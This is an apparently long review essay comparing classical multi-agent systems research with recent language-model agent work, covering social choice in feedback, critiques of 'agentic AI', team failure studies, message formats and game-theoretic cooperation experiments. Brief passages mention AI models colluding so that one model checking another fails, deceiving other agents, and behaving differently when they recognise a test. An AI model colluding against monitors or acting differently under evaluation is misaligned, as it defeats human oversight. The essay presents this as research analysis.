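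*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), which Conitzer wrote with other voting theorists and AI researchers, argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. The paper's complaint resembles the one about multi-agent systems, but it concerns how developers train models, not the agendas on cooperation.

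As a small example of what can go wrong, suppose three people rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–0 |

A majority prefers A to either of the others. But if the scoring function is trained on every comparison equally often, the usual method ranks the answers by how many comparisons they win. B wins seven and A wins six, so the model learns to prefer B. Without C, A would have come first. A developer can therefore change what the model learns by including an answer that everyone considers worse than B.

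B may still be the right choice, since two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count, and some defend it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Developers can therefore use the theory to see what they give up with each rule, but they still have to choose one.

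*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* lists work that had already begun to close the gap, including a paper that maps voting theory onto this kind of training and an experiment by Anthropic with public input on a model's principles. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of later research, credits the theory with exposing failures in how developers combine feedback, but finds that classical social choice alone misses distinctive aspects of alignment. An election usually has few enough candidates for each voter to consider them all, whereas a language model can give endlessly many answers and each person judges only a few. The scoring function must therefore also estimate what people would think of answers that nobody has seen.

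## Multi-agent researchers' published criticism of language-model agent work, 2025

By 2025, developers were linking language models into teams where one might plan, another write code and a third check it. Many called these teams multi-agent systems. Three papers by established multi-agent researchers objected that these developers used the field's name but not its methods. La Malfa and colleagues, who include Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck, wrote a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Botti criticised the new vocabulary in June. In November, Dignum and Dignum's *Agentifying Agentic AI* compared ten of the field's concepts with current practice.

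| Paper | Whom it accuses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | Researchers who build systems from several language models, and companies that publish tools for doing so | Surveys of recent papers, and other researchers' tests of language models |
| Botti | Companies and commentators who present "agentic AI" as something new | Web articles, including ones from IBM and the software company Softude |
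| Dignum and Dignum | Builders of "agentic AI" | A table of ten concepts, with everyday examples |

None of the three papers criticizes the safety agendas. La Malfa and colleagues even cite Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, alongside Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 paper, when they define social behaviour. The other two papers cite neither Clifton's agenda nor Dafoe and colleagues'. All three papers criticize newer work for neglecting the older field, but none includes a count of how often newer work cites it.

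### Four charges

La Malfa and colleagues start from the standard view that an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and interacts with other agents. They grant that language models react and take initiative, but object that developers don't train them to interact. Developers train a model to answer one user's requests, then prompt one copy to act as a planner and another as a critic. Some systems involve even less interaction, because they ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer.

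This objection concerns how developers make the models and doesn't settle how well the models cooperate. The models may learn a good deal about working with others from their training text, which includes negotiations, meetings and arguments. La Malfa and colleagues therefore also need evidence that the models cooperate poorly, and much of the evidence they cite dates from 2023.

La Malfa and colleagues' second criticism concerns the environment, which is everything outside an agent that it perceives and acts on. Multi-agent researchers usually design an environment without assuming how its agents work, so that people, robots and trading programs could all take part. La Malfa and colleagues say that newer systems are designed on the assumption that every participant is a language model that reads and writes text. To check this, they classified the environments in 112 papers published between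 2023 and April 2025, which they took from the "Benchmark & Evaluation" section of a public reading list.

| Property | Question | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Does each agent see everything? | No, only part |
| Predictability | Does the same action always have the same result? | Yes |
| Temporality | Does each state depend on earlier ones? | Yes |
| Evolution | Does the environment change in steps or continuously? | In steps |
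| Manipulation | Can the agents change it? | Yes |

The vast majority of the papers also represented the environment as text. The results cover only papers that state these properties or let a reader infer them. La Malfa and colleagues don't say how many people classified the papers or how often they agreed.

The survey supports the charge about text. Its other findings are harder to count as faults, because La Malfa and colleagues classified no older papers for comparison. In earlier work, Shoham and Tennenholtz's simulated robots also moved in steps on a predictable grid. Benchmark designers also choose simple environments because they make results easier to score.

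La Malfa and colleagues also argue that an environment containing language models can't be fully deterministic, because the models may respond differently to the same input. This confuses the environment with the agents in it. Chess is a deterministic environment even if one player picks moves by tossing a coin. They are right, though, that in practice a designer can guarantee that a safety check will run at a certain moment, but not how a language model will respond to it.

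The third criticism concerns timing and messages. Suppose one agent analyses data that another sends at irregular intervals. If a new batch arrives before the first agent has finished the last one, the system needs a rule, such as storing the batch or telling the sender to wait. Researchers have studied agents that act at independent times since the 1990s, but most teams of language-model agents work in a fixed sequence or in parallel. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 papers from 2022 to 2025 that model or discuss independent timing. For scale, they mention a list of more than 1,400 papers on language-model agents, but they don't say they checked them all, so 22 in 1,400 is not a reliable proportion.

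This criticism depends less than the others on how capable the models are, because the software around any model, however good, still needs a rule for messages that arrive halfway through a task.

Finally, La Malfa and colleagues object that researchers report "emergent" behaviour, which appears only when agents interact, without defining or measuring it. In one well-known simulated society, prompting a single agent led others to behave in complex ways. Another project placed agents in the game Minecraft and described what looked like steps towards a civilisation. La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers that mention emergence and found that only a few defined clear measures, while most described notable episodes. They acknowledge the reply that biologists also began by observing flocks of birds and colonies of ants. But without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether the interaction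 caused the behaviour or one model would have produced it alone.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested two models, Gemini and Gemma, with communication, memory or reasoning removed. Coordination fell most when the agents could not communicate. They had used messages in ordinary language to settle what to do together, who should act and when, which theories of teamwork had tried to specify in the 1990s.

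### New words for old systems

Botti traces "agentic" to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it in 1986 for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their circumstances. Industry writers now use "agentic AI" for a whole system and "AI agents" for its parts. IBM's example is a house where separate programs run the heating, the lights and the appliances, while an overall system pursues the owner's goal of saving energy. Botti replies that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. Botti finds "multiagentic" even less useful, since "multi-agent" is already an adjective.

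A new name can hide older work from people who search by keyword. But to show that this has done harm, Botti would need a case of engineers rebuilding an old method badly because they didn't know about it. The nearest examples are two recent communication schemes that Botti says echo the agent languages of the 1990s. La Malfa and Wooldridge co-authored one of them, Agora, so ignorance of the field can't explain its resemblance to those languages.

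Botti asks the older field to change as well. The field's development platforms evolved very slowly, while builders of language-model agents produced dozens of frameworks within about two years. Older agents also had trouble acquiring knowledge, which language models supply. Botti suggests keeping an agent's goals and commitments explicit and using a language model to make its plans.

### Ten concepts compared

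Dignum and Dignum go through the older field's main subjects and judge how far current systems use each.

| Concept | Judgement of current systems | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit beliefs, desires and intentions | Not explicit | An agent stops looking for flights when only absurd routes remain |
| Communication protocols | Ad hoc, in ordinary language | An agent can ask for a fact without setting off further enquiries |
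| Mechanism design | Rarely applied | Trucks bid to deliver packages, and the cheapest wins |
| Joint planning | Shallow | A change of flight leads to a change of hotel dates |
| Negotiation and argumentation | Absent | A customer pays less to move furniture if the date is flexible |
| Norms, institutions and roles | Not modelled | A secretary brings coffee to a meeting but not to the boss's home |
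| Trust and reputation | Absent | A buyer avoids a suspiciously cheap ticket seller |
| Voting | Not used | Agents choose a meeting time without seeing each other's votes |
| Game theory | Minimal | An agent predicts reactions from the others' preferences |
| Theory of mind | Very rudimentary | An agent assumes that a doctor knows medicine |

No survey supports these judgements, and some are too strong. La Malfa and colleagues complain that several language-model systems amount to majority voting, which conflicts with the claim that such systems don't use voting. The claim that negotiation was absent is also too strong, since Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, used a language model to negotiate with people in the board game Diplomacy.

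The paper is more persuasive about guarantees. Dignum and Dignum imagine an agent that books a flight to a conference and a return after the last session. Next time, it books the return for the morning of the last day because that ticket is on sale. A traditional agent might have no rule for this situation and would stop and ask. The language-model agent always produces some result, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, other agents may have acted on it. Dignum and Dignum therefore propose starting with a traditional agent and using a language model only for particular steps, where the model would find a way to carry out an action and the agent would check that the result was as expected.

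The researchers' argument about norms is weaker. They point out that people accept some violations, such as speeding to get a partner in labour to hospital. They expect language models to have trouble detecting such exceptions because they are rare and varied. But a designer who writes rules by hand also has to foresee each exception, and a model trained on human writing has at least a chance of recognising one that nobody listed.

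Dignum and Dignum blame the AAMAS community as well as newcomers, accepting that it "has failed to communicate and leverage their own work". This weakens any suggestion that the newcomers were merely careless, but it doesn't make the older results less useful.

### Evidence from older models

La Malfa and colleagues rely mainly on tests from 2023 to support the claim that language models struggle to infer what other agents believe and intend. They cite one 2024 study both as evidence of this weakness and in support of the opposite view. They also cite two systems from 2023, CAMEL and MetaAgents. In CAMEL, pairs of models swapped roles by accident, repeated instructions or got stuck in endless exchanges. In MetaAgents, models drifted from their assigned identities and claimed skills they didn't have.

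Developers have replaced those models several times since, so these results can't show what current models are unable to do. Even by mid-2025, coordination depended heavily on the model. *AgentsNet* (2025) gave groups of language-model agents standard problems from distributed computing. All agents must agree on one answer in the consensus task, neighbours must choose different labels in the colouring task, and the agents must select a small group that touches every link in the network in the vertex-cover task. Scores are the fraction of problems solved, and the last column also covers two tasks not shown here.

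| Model | Consensus | Colouring | Vertex cover | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The overall score rose from 0.48 to 0.69 between two generations of Gemini Flash. All of these models are now out of date. Dignum and Dignum's remark that agentic AI is "notoriously weak" at producing and assessing chains of argument is also out of date, since leading models now work through long formal proofs.

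Better models haven't removed every problem. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test of how well agents keep track of what others know, reports that agents often fail to combine the information each holds, even after sharing it. Some of the criticism also never depended on models being weak, since a more capable model may still vary its answers, and its internal workings remain hard for another company's agent to inspect.

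### Why teams of language models fail

La Malfa and colleagues take their main figure for poor cooperation from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). For that paper, six experts read more than 200 records of language-model teams at work, from seven software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

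| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Faulty specification of the task or roles | 42% |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% |
| Poor checking of the result | 21% |

The 37 per cent is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often teams fail or whether a single agent would have done better. La Malfa and colleagues cite it to argue that models need training in cooperation, but Cemri and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the design of the system rather than from weaknesses in the underlying model. That conclusion better supports Dignum and Dignum, who want builders to design coordination explicitly.

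Cemri and colleagues did not show that older methods would prevent these failures. In two case studies, they changed the prompts and structure of a team, which improved success rates only modestly. But several of the failures resemble ones that Tambe met with simulated helicopters in the 1990s. For instance, an agent may withhold information its partners need, which STEAM's general rules were meant to prevent. A direct test would compare a language-model team's failures with and without those rules.

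Such a test might show little or no benefit. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two ways of telling agents what their peers had tried. Both did slightly worse than no coordination at recovering from a failed first attempt. On the 29 tasks where both had failed at first, each succeeded on 28 per cent of second attempts. Neither was a classical method, but the result shows that adding a coordination mechanism doesn't necessarily help.

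The failure study also covers only part of what the older field studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues examined agents with a common controller and workspace. Some of the failures they found, such as a conversation that resets, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records. Other failures arise only when agents serve different people and hold private information. For example, an agent that shares everything it knows may help the team but expose its owner's private information. Research on negotiation between self-interested programs is most relevant to these cases, which the 37 per cent figure doesn't cover.

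### Whether formal messages help

All three critical papers recommend more structured communication. La Malfa and colleagues give the example of "a car is coming", which could be a plain report or a warning to get out of the way. The labels in KQML and FIPA-ACL are meant to remove this ambiguity. La Malfa and colleagues use the theory behind these labels loosely, describing a statement with no intended effect as "illocutionary". J. L. Austin used that word for the act a speaker performs in saying something, such as warning or promising.

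Dignum and Dignum offer a better example. Someone who wants to avoid a visitor has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already has the arrival time, because asking the visitor and explaining who wants to know would be embarrassing. A traditional system would distinguish these cases with two types of request.

A language-model agent can make the same distinction in English by writing, "Check your own records, and don't contact the visitor." A formal label makes the request precise, but neither the label nor the English wording can guarantee that an agent built by somebody else will comply.

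Experiments have tested structured messages, though without the formal meanings that FIPA gave its messages. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, ran a small language model in five roles: restating a problem, planning, solving, checking and judging. The roles exchanged JSON, a format that labels each piece of data, in one version and plain text in the other.

| Method | School maths problems solved |
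|---|---|
| One call to the model | 75.0% |
| Five roles, JSON messages | 45.0% |
| Five roles, plain text | 82.0% |
| Two calls, the second to check the first | 86.2% |

The model produced faulty JSON 30 to 40 per cent of the time, and after each error the next role received jumbled fragments. Prajapati and Mohite tested the JSON version on 200 problems and the others on 500, but this difference in sampling is unlikely to explain a 37-point gap. The result applies to small models, since larger ones produce JSON reliably, but it shows that a rigid format can do more harm than the ambiguity it is meant to remove.

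A looser structure worked better. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) required each message to state an action, the evidence behind it and its result, and excluded the agent's private reasoning. In one test, two agents each had half the documents needed to answer a question. The table gives results for the largest of three models on one set of questions. The score measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. Tokens are the word fragments the model processes.

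| Method | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, full history kept | 50.1 | 8,857 |
| Each agent reads only the latest message | 54.2 | 5,871 |
| Debate followed by a majority vote | 60.3 | 12,258 |
| Action, evidence and result | 61.5 | 4,821 |

In Huang and colleagues' main experiments, this format used 38.7 per cent fewer tokens on average, with similar or better results. La Malfa and colleagues had objected that existing ways of shortening messages needed resource-intensive tuning that didn't carry over to new tasks. This format needs no training. Huang and colleagues also applied it to two programs that repair software, and on one it halved the input tokens without reducing the number of problems solved.

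Another of their findings supports Levesque and colleagues' earlier view that joint commitment includes a duty to report when a goal is finished. Agents that passed on only their finished work took more turns, because the messages included no signal to stop.

The content of these messages was still ordinary English, so the experiment is evidence for tidy messages but not for formal ones. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026), which measures the overhead of newer protocols, notes that KQML and FIPA-ACL required agents to share definitions in advance, which proved difficult in open or fast-changing settings. Language models reduce the need for shared definitions because they can interpret unfamiliar wording.

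Recent standards such as A2A, which connects agents, and MCP, which connects agents to tools, fix the layout of a message but don't check that both sides understand it the same way. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the example of a request to book a flight to New York, where the two sides may mean different things by "New York". FIPA-ACL would not have solved this either, because it let a sender name the vocabulary in use but could not reconcile two different vocabularies. *G2CP* (2026) avoids the problem by having messages refer to items in a shared knowledge graph, which works only if the agents' owners are willing to share one.

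The old definitions of messages such as "inform" also assume that the receiver can form a lasting belief. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, explain that a traditional knowledge base can store a new fact permanently and use it in every later answer. Telling a language model that a company has a new chief executive affects only the current conversation, unless someone retrains the model or the surrounding software stores the fact. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) repeats Singh's 1999 objection to definitions based on belief and supports defining messages by the commitments they create.

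Commitments are the strongest reason to keep some formal structure. An agent may understand a promise and still break it, and a public record of the obligation would let others see the breach. Neither experiment on message formats tested this, because all the agents in each system worked for the same user.

Some builders of language-model agents have adopted the older field's labels anyway. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight message types drawn from FIPA-ACL, including "inform", "propose" and "reject".

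### The case against the older designs

According to La Malfa and colleagues, industry's main reply is that a simple controlling program is enough. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have published tools in which such a program gives each model its task and collects the result. Smith had avoided a central controller in 1980 because its failure would stop the whole network. A company that runs all its agents on its own servers may reasonably accept that risk. But a central controller doesn't help two companies whose agents have to bargain, since neither will want the other to run it.

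A more radical reply is to use fewer agents. *ToMAS* reviews earlier comparisons and finds that simpler systems generally beat teams given the same budget. Prajapati and Mohite found this on maths, where two calls to the model beat five roles and used less than a seventh of the tokens. But their simple method failed badly on programming problems, where an instruction that forced the model to rewrite its answer fixed 4 programs and broke 51. Research on teamwork has little to add where a single agent can do the whole job, but a single agent can't replace a negotiation between parties with different interests.

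Others argue that agents should organise themselves. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) compared four ways of coordinating the same agents on the same tasks. In a pilot with eight agents, the best method scored 44 per cent higher than the worst. The best was a hybrid in which agents worked in sequence and saw what earlier agents had completed. A central coordinator and full autonomy both did less well, and under full autonomy agents duplicated each other's roles. The result counts against fixed hierarchies but supports the older field's basic claim that the rules of coordination matter. In this experiment they mattered about as much as the choice of model, or more.

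Some older methods need adapting before language-model agents can use them. *COALESCE* (2025), a proposal for outsourcing tasks between such agents, considers Smith's Contract Net. Contract Net bidding works well for delivery trucks, which can calculate the cost of a detour. A language model's skills are harder to state in a bid, and its performance varies from one attempt to the next. Suppose one agent accurately reports that it succeeds at a task 80 per cent of the time, while another claims 95 per cent but succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. A manager that relies on these claims will choose the worse agent. The older field's work on reputation can help the manager correct such claims, but only after it has seen enough of each agent's results.

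## Cooperative AI research on language-model agents and its use of older results, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Lewis Hammond, who works at the foundation, wrote it with 43 co-authors, including Clifton and Oesterheld as well as established multi-agent researchers such as Michael Wellman, David Parkes and Kate Larson. Hammond and colleagues catalogue the ways groups of advanced agents could do harm, whereas Clifton's 2020 agenda mainly listed research questions and Dafoe and colleagues listed capabilities that agents need.

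### Three kinds of failure and seven risk factors

The catalogue has three kinds of failure. Miscoordination means that agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways to reach it. Conflict means that agents with different goals reach one outcome when another was possible that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion means that agents cooperate when people would rather they competed.

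To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When the two shared a road, they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots avoided collisions because every programmer had accepted the same social law. The cars in this experiment followed different laws that were each sensible but incompatible, and a driver who meets another only once can't find out in time which law the other follows.

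Conflict includes the overuse of shared resources, such as overfishing, as well as wars and lawsuits. In the GovSim benchmark, 15 language models had to share a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

Dafoe and colleagues had mentioned collusion as a danger, but Hammond and colleagues treat it as a failure in its own right. Their main example comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. The algorithms raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Devices that make promises credible help cartels as much as they help peace treaties. Collusion also matters for safety because several plans for controlling AI rely on one model to check another, which fails if the two cooperate.

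Seven risk factors can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause a failure |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive each other or miss a deal |
| Network effects | A small change spreads through the group, as when errors build up while models repeatedly rewrite a news story |
| Selection pressures | Training and competition favour agents with harmful habits |
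| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other form feedback loops, as trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make dangerous threats |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with new abilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent infects others |

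Bargaining theorists had studied private information and commitment for decades. Much of the rest of Hammond and colleagues' list comes from research on complex systems and computer security, which they added to the usual game theory.

### What the 2025 report cites

The 2025 report cites at least four of the seven multi-agent researchers missing from Clifton's 2020 reference list. It cites Shoham and Tennenholtz on designing norms, Jennings on joint intentions, Sandholm and Lesser on levelled commitment, and several papers that Wooldridge co-wrote. No entry in its reference list has Kraus or Rosenschein as first author.

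Two of these citations fill gaps in both 2020 agendas. The 2025 report cites Sandholm and Lesser on exit fees in its section on commitment and trust, to which Clifton contributed. It cites a 1993 paper by Jennings on joint intentions in its discussion of who is accountable when several AIs act together.

The report suggests that similar agents might cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. It credits this reasoning to Steven Brams, David Lewis and Douglas Hofstadter, who all published before 1984, earlier than any source for it in the multi-agent literature. A third gap is that the report leaves out Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, who applied similar reasoning to programs.

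Most of the older work gets a brief mention, as it did in Dafoe and colleagues' paper. For example, Shoham and Tennenholtz's work is one of three references given for the remark that designers may choose norms for their agents. A reader doesn't learn that finding a useful social law can be computationally intractable, or which restrictions make it easier. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied decentralised coordination for decades. Their description of the risks from advanced agents as "systematically underappreciated and understudied" may still irritate people who have worked on coordination since the 1980s.

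By 2026 the two communities also shared people, money and meetings. Larson, for example, co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the 2025 report and helped run a track of AAMAS 2026. The foundation ran fellowships and a summer retreat, and helped pay for two experimental studies that Conitzer co-wrote. Those studies tested several older results on today's agents, so they are a better guide than these ties to whether the older work still applies.

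### Mechanisms that should make selfish agents cooperate

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four ways to change a game so that selfish players have reason to cooperate: repetition, reputation, mediators and payments between players. All four ideas are older than language models. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma around 1980, and the biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modelled reputation in 1998. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed mediators in 2009. The use of payments goes back to the economist Ronald Coase in 1960.

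The experiment used six language models and four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. These are Clifton's payoffs with 3 added to each, so the incentives are the same.

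When the game is repeated, the same players meet again after each round with probability 0.8. With these payoffs, the threat of permanently losing a partner's cooperation can sustain cooperation if that probability is at least one half.

Under reputation, players change partners every round and see their new partner's recent record. One version also shows them the records of the partner's earlier partners, so a player can tell whether a past defection was a deserved punishment.

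A mediator makes moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. For example, it might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player never does worse by delegating to this mediator than by defecting. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program follows much the same rule, but with a mediator the players don't have to read each other's code.

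Under a contract, the players transfer points to each other according to their moves. If a defector must give a cooperator 2 points, for example, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The models had to write the mediators and contracts themselves, then vote on which proposal to use.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that if a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome is better for every player, each of these mechanisms has an equilibrium that gives the players the better payoffs. For repetition and reputation, this holds if further rounds are likely enough. The strongest version of the result for reputation also requires the fuller record. The proof resembles those of older folk theorems, in which players follow an agreed path and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

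The models' results varied far more. In the table, 0 per cent means that everyone defects and 100 per cent means that everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | Share of the possible gain | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not calculated |
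| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

These figures are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism, and theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. But anyone choosing a mechanism for real agents needs to know that contracts achieved more than three times as much as the fuller reputation system.

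Without a mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most games, and the simulated competition drove out such cooperative models. This outcome was consistent with Sandholm and Robert Crites's 1996 study of learning programs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Tewolde and colleagues cite for the lesson that competitive pressure in a single-round dilemma tends to produce defection. With a mechanism, the same pressure favored cooperation, because the models that cooperated scored best.

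The most surprising results concerned reputation. Seeing the records of a partner's earlier partners should help players distinguish a cheat from someone who punished a cheat, but the models cooperated less when they had this information. They also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with a newcomer with no record, and they cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although this makes a good reputation less valuable. One possible explanation is that the models handle long histories badly. An earlier experiment suggested that people give more under a form of indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity, so results from human groups may be a poor guide to how these models behave.

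Contracts and mediators worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about trust, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts ensured that a player would never lose by contributing. Weaker models often failed to delegate even to a good mediator, but they accepted good contracts more readily.

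The games were small, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. The experiment also guaranteed that the mediator followed its plan and that every payment arrived. Sandholm and Lesser's exit fees rest on the same assumption, which Clifton doubted would hold for AIs beyond the reach of any court. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work games in which players can read each other's programs.

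### Cooperation with a similar agent

Genesereth and colleagues argued in the 1980s that an agent has reason to cooperate, even without enforcement, if it is sure the other agent runs the same decision procedure. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested a graded version of this idea on nine language models. They told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, varying the figure from 0 to 100 per cent.

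How high X must be for cooperation to be the better choice depends on what the other player does when it doesn't match your choice. Suppose X, as a fraction, is the probability that its choice matches yours. If it defects whenever it doesn't match you, you expect 2X from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better when X is above one half. If it instead does the opposite of what you do, X must be above three quarters, the same threshold as in the earlier calculation for players who reason alike. Most models that reasoned this way made the first assumption, and a few made the second.

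Six of the nine models behaved roughly as these calculations predict. They always defected at 0 per cent, and each began to cooperate every time at some point between 60 and 80 per cent. The other three did not:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it treated the other player's choice as independent of its own.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials when the score was 80 per cent, but stopped cooperating as the score rose to 100.
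- GPT-4o chose at random throughout, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

Kundu and colleagues ran each setting only ten times, but a further test supports the calculation. They increased the benefit of the other player's cooperation by 3 points, so that mutual cooperation gave each player 5 points and lone defection gave 6. Under the first assumption, you should then cooperate when 5X is above 1, which means similarity above 20 per cent. With an extra 7 points, the threshold falls to 11 per cent. Three of the five models in this test cooperated almost every time once the similarity score reached 10 to 30 per cent.

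Kundu and colleagues use this reasoning to define a new kind of equilibrium. An agent considering changing its strategy assumes that the other agent will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its old strategy. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the agents must choose the best outcome they can reach by acting alike. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium once b is above one half. In some games, no such equilibrium exists for values of b between 0 and 1. The theory describes the reasoning of many models, but a causal decision theorist would still say that those models should defect.

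A more serious problem is that the models rarely distinguished meaningful scores from meaningless ones. Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from one of ten tests, ranging from moral dilemmas to everyday interests, but the choice of test made little difference. For two of the tests, the score measured only how similar the agents' random coin tosses or die rolls were, which does not predict how they will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma, of the five models tested, recognised this, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude treated the random results as a reason to cooperate. An opponent could exploit such trust by supplying a false score and then defecting.

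Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores for pairs of models. One method measured how often the models gave the same answers. In the second, each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged how similar they were. The models then played with these scores, and the table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved.

| Basis of the score | Agreement between answers | Models' own judgement |
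|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 73% | 73% |
| Personality test | 71% | 63% |
| Problems in decision theory | 43% | 55% |
| Very hard academic questions | 2% | 62% |

The largest difference is in the last row. The models' answers to the academic questions differed so much that the agreement scores led almost all of them to defect. But after they read each other's reasoning, they judged themselves similar and often cooperated. It isn't clear which score is more accurate, since two models can disagree about chemistry and still approach a Prisoner's Dilemma the same way.

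The older prediction therefore held for most models, but they also cooperated when there was no evidence for its main condition. Kundu and colleagues trace the idea to Hofstadter and to philosophers and economists, and do not cite Genesereth or Rosenschein. The omission probably mattered little, because the 1980s argument assumed an agent already certain of the resemblance and so could not have helped them judge weak or misleading evidence of it.

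### A competition between prompts

In the 2010 negotiation competition held alongside AAMAS, teams entered purpose-built programs. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a later competition in which people wrote and repeatedly refined prompts for language-model negotiators. The organisers ran about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios and examined how far established principles of negotiation applied to these agents.

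The organisers complain that research on AI negotiation seldom uses established negotiation theory. Multi-agent researchers make a similar complaint, but negotiation theory was developed largely for people. The organisers conclude that it is still relevant, and that negotiation between AIs also needs its own theories.

This broad conclusion about principles of negotiation doesn't confirm or refute a specific prediction such as Zeuthen's rule for who should concede. To test that rule, researchers would need to know each side's value for every offer, then check whether the agent with less to lose from a breakdown held out longer. There were enough negotiations for such a test, so researchers could still use competitions like this one to test the older theory of bargaining between programs.

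### The case against more Prisoner's Dilemmas

Cecilia Tilli, who helps direct the Cooperative AI Foundation's research and grants, doubts that experiments with simple games can show how advanced agents will behave. Tilli gives several reasons in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Simple games are easy to score but differ greatly from real situations, while complicated games make it hard to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. The wording of a game can affect a model's choice more than the payoffs do, and models' training data probably includes material about the classic games. Models may also cooperate because they are bad at pursuing goals, or behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested.

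The two sets of experiments support some of these points. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suspect that its simplicity or frequent appearance in training data may explain this. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated much less when given a score for how different the players were rather than how similar, although the two scores can carry the same information. GPT-4o's behaviour fits the worry about incompetence, since it sometimes identified one action as best but still chose at random to remain unpredictable.

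That worry applies less to the newer models, whose written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs. Tilli's argument is also weaker against an experiment that compares mechanisms, because when the same models play the same game with and without a contract, their familiarity with the game can't by itself explain the difference. Familiarity could still affect the size of the difference, and the result may not carry over to a real market.

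Tilli proposes to study separate properties of agents, grouped into five clusters.

| Cluster | Example |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Does the agent dislike seeing others do well? |
| Understanding itself and others | Can it tell whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep a promise at a cost to itself? |
| Norms | Does it punish others who break them? |
| Strategy | Does it look for Pareto improvements? |

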